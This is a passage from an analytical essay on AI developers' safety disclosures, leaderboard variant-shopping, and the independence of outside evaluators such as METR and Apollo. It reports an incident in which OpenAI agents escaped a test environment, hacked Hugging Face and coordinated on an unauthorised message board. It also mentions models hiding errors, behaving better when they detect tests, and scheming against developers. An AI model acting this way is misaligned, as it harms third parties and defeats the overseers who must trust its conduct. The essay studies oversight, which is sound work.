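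If 90% hold a result instead, only 100 developers have an innocent reason for silence, so customers become more suspicious and the cut-off falls to 24. About 68% of silent developers are then hiding a bad result, compared with about 29% in the first case. If 99% hold a result, the cut-off falls to 9.

The general formula makes it clear what moves the cut-off. If q is the share of developers with a result and T is the cut-off, then

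T = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (T ÷ 100) × (T ÷ 2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × (T ÷ 100)]

The numerator is the total quality of the two silent groups, and the denominator is their combined size. As q rises, the innocent group shrinks and raises the average less.

A rule that requires testing can therefore lead developers to publish bad results even if publication stays voluntary. This works only if customers know the test took place, because their suspicion depends on what they believe about q. The rule also helps honest developers. In the first case above, developers without a result had an average quality of 50, but customers estimated it at 41 because they could not tell these developers apart from those hiding results. Developers with high disclosure costs or trusting customers would still stay silent, because required testing does not remove those reasons for silence.

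When Chinese developers publish no safety results for a model, outsiders cannot tell what the silence means. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and for 22 of those the result came out after launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, though the companies may have run tests privately.

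If Dye's model explained all of this silence, a publication rate of 3.6% would imply that only about 7% of releases had a result to publish. Customers should then value a silent release only slightly lower, at about 49 instead of 50. The companies may well have tested many more releases than that and withheld the results for other reasons. In either case, when nearly every developer is silent, customers can learn little about a release from its developer's silence.

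A developer's silence is more informative after it has promised to publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on "loss of control", and may have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Readers expected a document because OpenAI had promised one, so they noticed when it did not appear. They still could not tell whether the assessment was late, unfavourable or unwritten.

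### What company reports omit

Most large Western developers publish reports with their main models, but what they leave out is often the reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It published results from four biology tests of its o3 model. It described one test as reaching saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded that o3 was still below its "high" risk threshold, or what result would have changed that conclusion.

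The only evidence on biological risk that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro was its scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic warned in its Claude Sonnet 3.7 report that one biology benchmark had become too easy to be useful for ruling out danger, but did not repeat the warning in its Claude 4 report. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks but published no results. By Dye's logic, this silence should count against Meta more than it would against a company that never mentioned testing, because Meta had revealed that results existed.

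Later reports contain more evidence, but Mowshowitz's question about the biology threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2 points to the same gap.

Researchers have measured omissions more systematically for social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. It scored each for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Scores ranged from 0 for no mention to 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

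Part of that difference arises because the researchers searched for third-party studies by topic. A study of bias was in the sample because it covered bias, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. Changes over time are more revealing. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

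Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies worried about looking bad, "so they just don't report anything". Another said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

Silence about environmental impact differs from silence about privacy and labour conditions. Developers used to publish their environmental impact, so they evidently can measure it, and customers could reasonably suspect the ones that stopped. Developers lack reliable ways to measure privacy and labour conditions, and many may have nothing to report. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned labour conditions, and outsiders could hardly supply the missing information, because they cannot see whom a company employs or on what terms.

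Even detailed reports tend to leave out the circumstances of a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from developers and outside organisations, scoring each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested, averaging 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on what access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 on how they were chosen and paid. If a report doesn't describe the evaluators' access, a reader cannot tell whether they found no dangerous behaviour because the model is safe or because the search was shallow.

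The broadest regular measure of what companies disclose is an annual index that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) helps to produce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates companies on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall is partly due to changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators harder, and four of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were new. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so scores partly depend on how much effort a company puts into taking part.

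The spread of scores is harder to dismiss. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five companies in the sample that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies have a reason to avoid a low score but little reason to seek a high one. If unravelling were at work, the best of the five would publish more to set itself apart, and the rest would follow. High scores are achievable, since IBM and AI21 Labs scored far higher, averaging 81, and AI21 had climbed from 25 to 66 in two years.

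### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can publish a true result and leave out how many attempts it took. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests across 243 models. They found that the site let a few favoured companies test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. By their count, Google tested 10 private variants between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images.

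Every score includes some luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average, even if the variants are equally good. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories could have ranked between them by luck alone. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points, so luck could easily explain a 17-point gap. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though that gap may include a real difference in quality.

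The size of the advantage for a company like Meta is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The researchers acknowledge that several of them, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The two identical copies show the basic problem without the simulation.

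Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use for training. The researchers collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

Chatbot Arena measures what people like, and a high score there is not evidence of safety. But the same selective reporting would ruin a safety test, even if every published statement were true. In the earlier example, safe systems pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. If a developer tries three variants of an unsafe system and the results are independent, it has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass to report. With ten variants, the chance is 89%, and a reported pass is then only about 1.1 times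 as likely from a developer with safe systems as from one with unsafe systems, down from 4.75 times.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. Readers could then discount a company's best score according to how many variants it tested.

### When punishing exaggeration produces silence

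Research on greenwashing suggests that exposing selective reporting, the usual response of its critics, can backfire. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwashing as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad, to create an overly positive image. Its example is American electric utilities that reported cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary government programme between 1995 and 2003 while their emissions rose. The rules allowed a company to report only its successful projects.

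In their model, a firm has two activities, each of which may succeed or fail, and the manager may or may not know each outcome. If the firm announces one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates and may punish it for hiding a failure. The activist leaves a firm alone if it says nothing about either activity.

Suppose a firm has two activities, each with an 80% chance of success. A success is worth 100 to the firm and a failure nothing, and the manager learns each outcome half the time. In this case, the manager has learned that one activity succeeded and the other failed. If the firm discloses both outcomes, the market values it at 100. If it discloses neither, the market values it at about 127, because most silent firms of this type lack information and will probably do well. If it discloses only the success, the market values it at about 167, so without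 punishment the firm greenwashes.

If the expected punishment is instead 100 points, announcing only the success is worth at most 80, so the firm stops doing it. But silence is still worth more than full disclosure (127 points to 100), so the firm says nothing. The activist has ended the exaggeration, but the public no longer hears about the success, which was real.

If a firm has a worse reputation, with each activity succeeding only 40% of the time, the market values its silence at no more than about 58, so the firm does better by disclosing both outcomes. Punishing exaggeration therefore leads firms with poor reputations to disclose more, but silences firms with good reputations and patchy knowledge of their own performance. If the manager of the well-regarded firm instead learns each outcome 90% of the time, the market treats silence as suspicious and values it at 90 or less, so the firm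 publishes everything. By improving managers' knowledge, required testing would thus make punishment less likely to silence well-regarded firms. It would also make it harder for firms to pass off bad results as missing information, as they can in Dye's model.

The evidence on whether AI companies disclose less when exaggeration is punished is indirect and mixed. Companies' falling disclosure on environmental impact and bias looks like a response to pressure, and one of Reuel's interviewees said the company played down the subject of bias in the current political climate. But the interviewees were worried about looking bad, which would lead a company to withhold bad news whether or not anyone punished exaggeration. Lyon and Maxwell describe a narrower effect, in which the threat of punishment for exaggeration leads companies to withhold good news too.

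AI critics also differ from the activist in the model because they criticize companies for staying silent. The Midas Project complained about missing documents, SemiAnalysis counted releases without results, and the transparency index lowers a company's score for each omission. This makes silence less attractive than it is in the model, at least for companies prominent enough to be noticed.

Some developers volunteer bad news. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, including hiding errors, under a new framework for reporting misalignment, according to The Irish Times' *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (2026). Simple disclosure models do not predict this, and Smith notes that they also fail to explain how often ordinary companies forecast bad results. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness,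 or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet.

The greenwashing result probably applies best to topics that no one expects developers to report on, such as labour conditions, and to smaller developers that few people watch. For severe risks at the largest companies, the greater danger is that critics punish developers for candour. The outcry over Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on some kinds of help was possible only because Anthropic had described the policy in the system card. Another developer could have concluded from the outcry that it should write shorter system cards.

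### The case for withholding

Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A full account of how a safeguard works, including the attacks that nearly succeeded, would help future attackers. Detailed results on biological tasks could show which steps a model helps with most. Published test questions could end up in training data and inflate later models' scores.

Trade secrets are a more contested reason for withholding evidence. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release lowers the firm's own future cash flows, and uses it to explain why managers disclose selectively. Smith adds that a firm gladly announces progress that will discourage its competitors but hesitates to announce good news that they can use. Competitors can use evidence that a research method works, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting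 much of METR's study of its research speed. Safety evidence often describes the same systems and methods that make a model commercially valuable, so developers can often give this excuse, and it is sometimes true.

Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity also discourages disclosure, so Reuel and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which are rules that protect companies from penalties for information they report in good faith.

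These reasons justify withholding a test's details more often than its existence. A developer can usually state which tests it ran and when, how many versions of the model it tried, and what result would have stopped the release, without helping an attacker or a rival much. For passages that have to be removed, Staufer and colleagues point to redaction as a simple method with plenty of precedent. Readers can see from a visible redaction that something was removed, which they can't see if the passage is silently omitted.

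Readers still cannot tell whether a redaction is necessary or merely convenient. Suppose secrecy is worth 30 points to every developer, so that in Verrecchia's model everyone below 60 stays silent. A developer at 55 with a sound AI model and real secrets to protect then looks the same as one at 5, and customers rate both at 30, the average for silent developers.

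## Why outside evaluators are doubted, and what makes them reliable

An outside evaluator can sometimes read the passages that a developer redacts and ask about tests left out of the system card. Readers then depend on the evaluator's honesty and skill as well as the developer's, and they benefit only if the evaluator would report bad news. If an evaluator approves every model it reviews, readers learn little from its approval.

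A developer can influence an evaluator by choosing or paying it, limiting what it sees, controlling what it publishes, or hiring its staff. The best evidence on how much choosing or paying an evaluator matters comes from factories in India.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have a private firm audit them every year. The firm measures emissions and reports them to the state regulator. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

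The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers moved a random half of the plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

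Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in chimney gas), when 59% actually did. So 93 of every 100 plants passed, but only 41 met the limit. Even if all 41 passed, only 44% of the plants that passed met the limit, compared with 41% of all plants.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

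The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. It also had advantages that AI evaluators lack. A second engineer could sample the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. The regulator could punish plants that broke the limit, so plants had a reason to pollute less once auditors reported honestly. Nobody has such a clear measure of severe AI risk. METR's researchers would not have been surprised if their estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had been off by half, so a second team could reach a different figure even if neither team had been lenient.

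Developers can also exploit honest disagreement between evaluators, a problem economists have studied in credit markets. A company that sells a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that published ratings can be too high even if every agency gives its honest opinion, because the seller collects several ratings and publishes the best. Sellers gain little by shopping around when a bond is simple, because agencies mostly agree about it, but they gain more when a bond is complex and agencies disagree more.

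Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 50, and three evaluators each give an honest estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within 2 points of that. The highest of the three estimates will be 51 on average. If the model is harder to judge and the estimates can fall anywhere within 20 points of 50, the highest will be 60 on average. If release requires a score of at least 55, the developer could never get a passing estimate in the first case, but would have a 76% chance of getting at least one in the second.

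*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models agencies that are willing to inflate ratings. An agency weighs the fee for a flattering rating against the business it would lose if investors found out. Suppose the fee is $1 million and the future business is worth $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $500,000 and the agency inflates the rating. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $2 million and an honest rating is more profitable. In the model, inflation is more likely in booms, when failures are rarer and more investors take ratings on trust. Competition can make things worse, because a seller who dislikes one agency's rating can go to another.

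Both models suggest that having more AI evaluators would not alone make reviews more reliable. Severe AI failures are rare, so a lenient evaluator is unlikely to be exposed, and frontier AI models are among the hardest things to rate. Outsiders can't tell whether developers already shop for evaluators, because a system card need not name an evaluator that the developer approached and then dropped.

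Outside evaluation is currently scarce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about two outside evaluations per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides most of the visible funding. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and the count gives a one-day test the same weight as a two-month study.

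METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, handle money differently. Apollo generally charges the organisations it works for a market rate. It does not accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under review. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

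METR relies on donations and on free use of companies' models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that such use is the main product these companies sell and can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also follows METR's donations back to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. A programme at the RAND Corporation, which Coefficient Giving had funded, gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

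METR probably faces more direct pressure from its need for access. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, and an evaluator without access has much less to offer its donors. This pressure exists whether the evaluator is funded by fees or donations.

### What the evaluator may see

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed three outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on 26 August and sets out the terms of the investigation.

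Six days was very little time to read the material. About 1,200 agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Three people reading for all six days would each have needed to get through almost 4,000 items a day.

OpenAI also had a say in which events the investigation covered. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the company defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood's copy of the report gives a longer period starting on 26 June. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal OpenAI team had already seen an agent use a message board in late May. That sighting became public, but a company that sets the dates of an inquiry into its own conduct can leave out the weeks in which it missed the warnings.

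Until recently, most outside evaluators tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before it releases anything. The risk also depends on the controls around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs, and an evaluator can't learn about these controls by sending the model questions.

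Several developers have been persuaded by these arguments to accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic, for example, gave a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, recommends in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such assessments run continuously. It recommends starting with how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and how well it has aligned its models.

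An evaluator also needs enough people to make use of its access. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges' account, and only some of them evaluate models, whereas Anthropic employs thousands. In early 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. One person working for three weeks can find vulnerabilities but can't establish that there are no others.

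### What the evaluator may publish

Developers usually review an evaluator's report before publication and remove confidential material. Readers can judge the effect of those cuts only if the evaluator describes them. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted it. Readers could not check this themselves, but the investigators had seen the full text.

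METR's heavily redacted autumn study of Anthropic gave readers less information. In November, a British parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information. White (2026) called the loss of outside checking a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

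Protecting trade secrets explains why Anthropic would withhold the evidence from competitors, but it is a weaker explanation for withholding it from lawmakers, who could read it in confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a redacted version of the audit report and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. That could let someone outside the company and the evaluator check whether the redactions were necessary.

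Evaluators can also negotiate for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo Research obtained this right for its four-month pilot at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". It would let readers tell whether evaluators found no sign of a problem or were unable to look for it, even if the evidence stayed secret.

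Evaluators also keep some information confidential. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, and the policy covers its funding and its relationships with developers as well as access to unreleased models. METR has good reasons for this, since companies would not share secrets with an organisation that leaked them, but it also means the public can't fully examine some of the relationships that bear on METR's independence.

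### Where evaluators come from and where they go

Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Other critics object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

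METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. The timing is a reasonable defence of the August report, but it does not settle whether the same investigator should examine OpenAI again.

The two complaints imply opposite biases. Friends and former colleagues of a company's staff might go easy on it, while members of a movement that worries about AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger. A finding is more persuasive when it runs against the bias a reader suspects. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, which should carry weight with readers who think METR is alarmist. It also found that those models may already have crossed the company's threshold. Anthropic did not accept that finding, but it should carry weight with readers who think METR is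 soft on the company.

METR discloses some of these ties itself. In a passage Gyges quotes, it says that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR's own conflict policy uses a looser test, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Staff should write down the full details of any conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks many people would, and asks how they would regard an evaluator of oil companies with the same ties.

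Formal disclosure rules can miss important conflicts. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a checklist question about whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. One of METR's evaluators was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the autumn study, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but the checklist did not reveal them.

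Other fields close these gaps with short, specific rules. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations treat a tie to a competitor as relevant, and panel members with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

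Strict rules on past employment would exclude many of the people who know how developers train and monitor their models. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former lab staff are well suited to the work. The Gujarat results offer some support for keeping experienced people and changing their incentives, since the same auditors became more truthful under different rules. But those rules dealt with fees and assignments, and no central fund can remove the incentive to be lenient for an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year. Banning evaluators from taking such a job for a year or two after the evaluation would address that incentive, and would exclude fewer experts than barring former employees.

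### Conditions for independence

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed an open letter on embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators have editorial control, disclose conflicts, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
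- Each company brings in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect specific interests, such as security and customers' data.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on continued funding if they reach them.
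- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Several of these conditions would have improved the Hugging Face investigation. For instance, full employee access would have let the investigators follow the events back to May without asking. The second condition also partly serves the same purpose as the re-checks in Gujarat, because two evaluators with similar access can expose each other's mistakes.

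The letter lets the developer choose which evaluators to invite, and pay them as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues go further on both points, calling for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of their co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, and so have an interest in a larger role for audits, but the proposal would subject those evaluators to outside checks they do not face today.

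Even a fully independent auditor can be wrong if the developer deceives it. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. This was the highest level anyone had reached when the paper appeared in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, take less on the company's word and examine the organisation as a whole. METR's autumn study had some of these features, since it drew on internal data and staff interviews, but it covered a single question.

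The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception on any point that mattered. Until somebody reaches that level, a clean report is stronger evidence about developers that cooperate honestly than about those that would hide logs or coach their staff, which are the developers outsiders most need to identify.

A report's value also declines with time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion automatically when an assumption stops being true, for example after a major change to the model. GovAI proposes a detailed report at least every quarter, which would address the same problem.

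### Checking claims or publishing evidence

Evaluators disagree about what they should produce. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says they should verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency towards subversion, that the model never attempted subversion while in use inside the company, and that the company would have detected any reasoning by the model about subversion.

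Each claim makes up for a weakness in another. A model might behave well in tests because it recognises them, so the evaluator also examines training and internal use. Internal logs might show no problems because the model hid its reasoning, so the evaluator asks whether anyone would have noticed this. Specific claims also make it harder for a developer to fall back on vague statements like "we take safety seriously", which no particular evidence would refute. By contrast, a single log of attempted sabotage would refute the third claim.

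Cotra thinks the field is not ready to focus on verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that developers' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company has made a set of public claims that covers the important questions. She notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An evaluator that certifies a claim using unreliable methods gives the developer more credibility than the evidence supports. Cotra thinks evaluators should instead investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

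She gives three reasons. Developers could learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and unlike company staff they have little to gain from faster development. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators' work, because a careless or friendly review looks the same as a thorough one when only the verdict is published.

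The last reason is the most relevant to the problem of capture. Published evidence serves part of the purpose of the Gujarat re-checks, because any competent reader can check the reasoning. Cotra concedes that readers would still have to trust that the evaluator had not invented or concealed data. Her team's Hugging Face report was not fully transparent, because it explained its methods but left out the prompts and code.

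Her proposal also conflicts with trade secrecy, because details that would let a rival copy a safety method may reveal how the developer trains its models. Developers may find it easier to publish evidence about monitoring or incidents than evidence about research speed, which describes a competitive advantage.

The two approaches can be combined. A developer could state Apollo's four claims, and the evaluator could publish the evidence for and against each one without declaring the model safe. This would show readers which claims had weak support and prevent the developer from choosing a vaguer claim after seeing the results.

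### Proving which test was run on which model

Readers can check some claims about a test without relying on anyone's honesty. Suppose a developer reports that model A scored 90 on test B. Readers might wonder whether the developer used a safer version of the model, altered the test or made up the score. Technical attestation uses cryptography and special hardware to rule out these possibilities.

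A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes a single number in the file, the hash changes. The developer publishes the hash of its model, and the evaluator publishes the hash of the test. Both then load their files into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. This environment computes both hashes, runs the test and signs a statement that lists the hashes and the score. The signature depends on a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built into the hardware. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with the published ones.

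Christoph Schnabl, Daniel Hugenroth, Bill Marino and Alastair Beresford built a prototype of such a system and ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). In their design, the evaluator never gets a copy of the model and the developer never sees the questions, so a private test set can stay private after use.

The signed statement covers one model and one run. A developer could still release a different model, unless the servers that answer customers also prove which model they are running. The developer could also test twenty versions and publish only the best signed score. A public log of every run would prevent that. Flaws in the chip could let an attacker forge a statement or read the questions, so readers have to trust the manufacturer.

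Attestation does not improve a bad test. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would, the hardware will still sign the misleading score. Attestation also cannot replace interviews with employees or reveal that a monitoring system has been off for months. It is most useful for routine tests that many developers run, where it would give evaluators more time for investigations that need judgment.

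### Who has to prove what

Some critics think that more independent evaluators would not solve the main problem. In their view, evaluators accept that companies may keep building and releasing models until an outsider shows that a particular one is dangerous. They argue that if AI could cause a catastrophe, companies should have to show that their work is safe. They add that evaluators divert money and talent from campaigns for binding laws, and give the public the impression that someone is managing the risks.

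The essay *The AI Eval Political Economy* warns that officials and the public become more used to ignoring evaluations each time evaluators publish worrying results, the developer releases the model anyway, and no visible harm follows. Opponents of regulation can then point to earlier warnings that came to nothing. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report fits part of this pattern, since METR's doubts about the threshold did not change the company's decision.

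The objection is right about voluntary evaluation, but the burden of proof depends mainly on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose evaluators study ten models. They find good evidence that three are safe, find that one is dangerous, and can't decide about the other six. With the same results, developers could release nine models if the rule allows any model not shown to be dangerous, but only three if it requires good evidence of safety.

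Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug unless the regulator objected within a set period. After 1962, the company needed the regulator's approval and had to show that the drug worked. The stricter rule increased demand for trials, because regulators could not have applied it without them. A strict rule for AI would likewise need people who can assess the developers' evidence.

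It is harder to establish whether evaluators have delayed such rules, since nobody can observe how lawmakers would have acted without the evaluators. Their public position is some evidence against the charge. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for its conditions to be "standardized, codified, and enforced", and describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider oversight. Apollo's four claims also place the burden on the developer, which must be able to make them to continue safely, although no law yet requires this.

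A legal duty to undergo evaluation can also fail if lawmakers define it badly. In 2021, New York City passed a law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group. CDT warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the people their products affect.

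## What happens to safety spending when claims are not believed

A developer pays for its safety work whether or not anyone believes its tests, reports and outside reviews. If customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, they will pay a price based on how safe they think such models are on average. A developer that makes its own model safer then bears the whole cost but raises that average only slightly.

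### Good sellers at average prices

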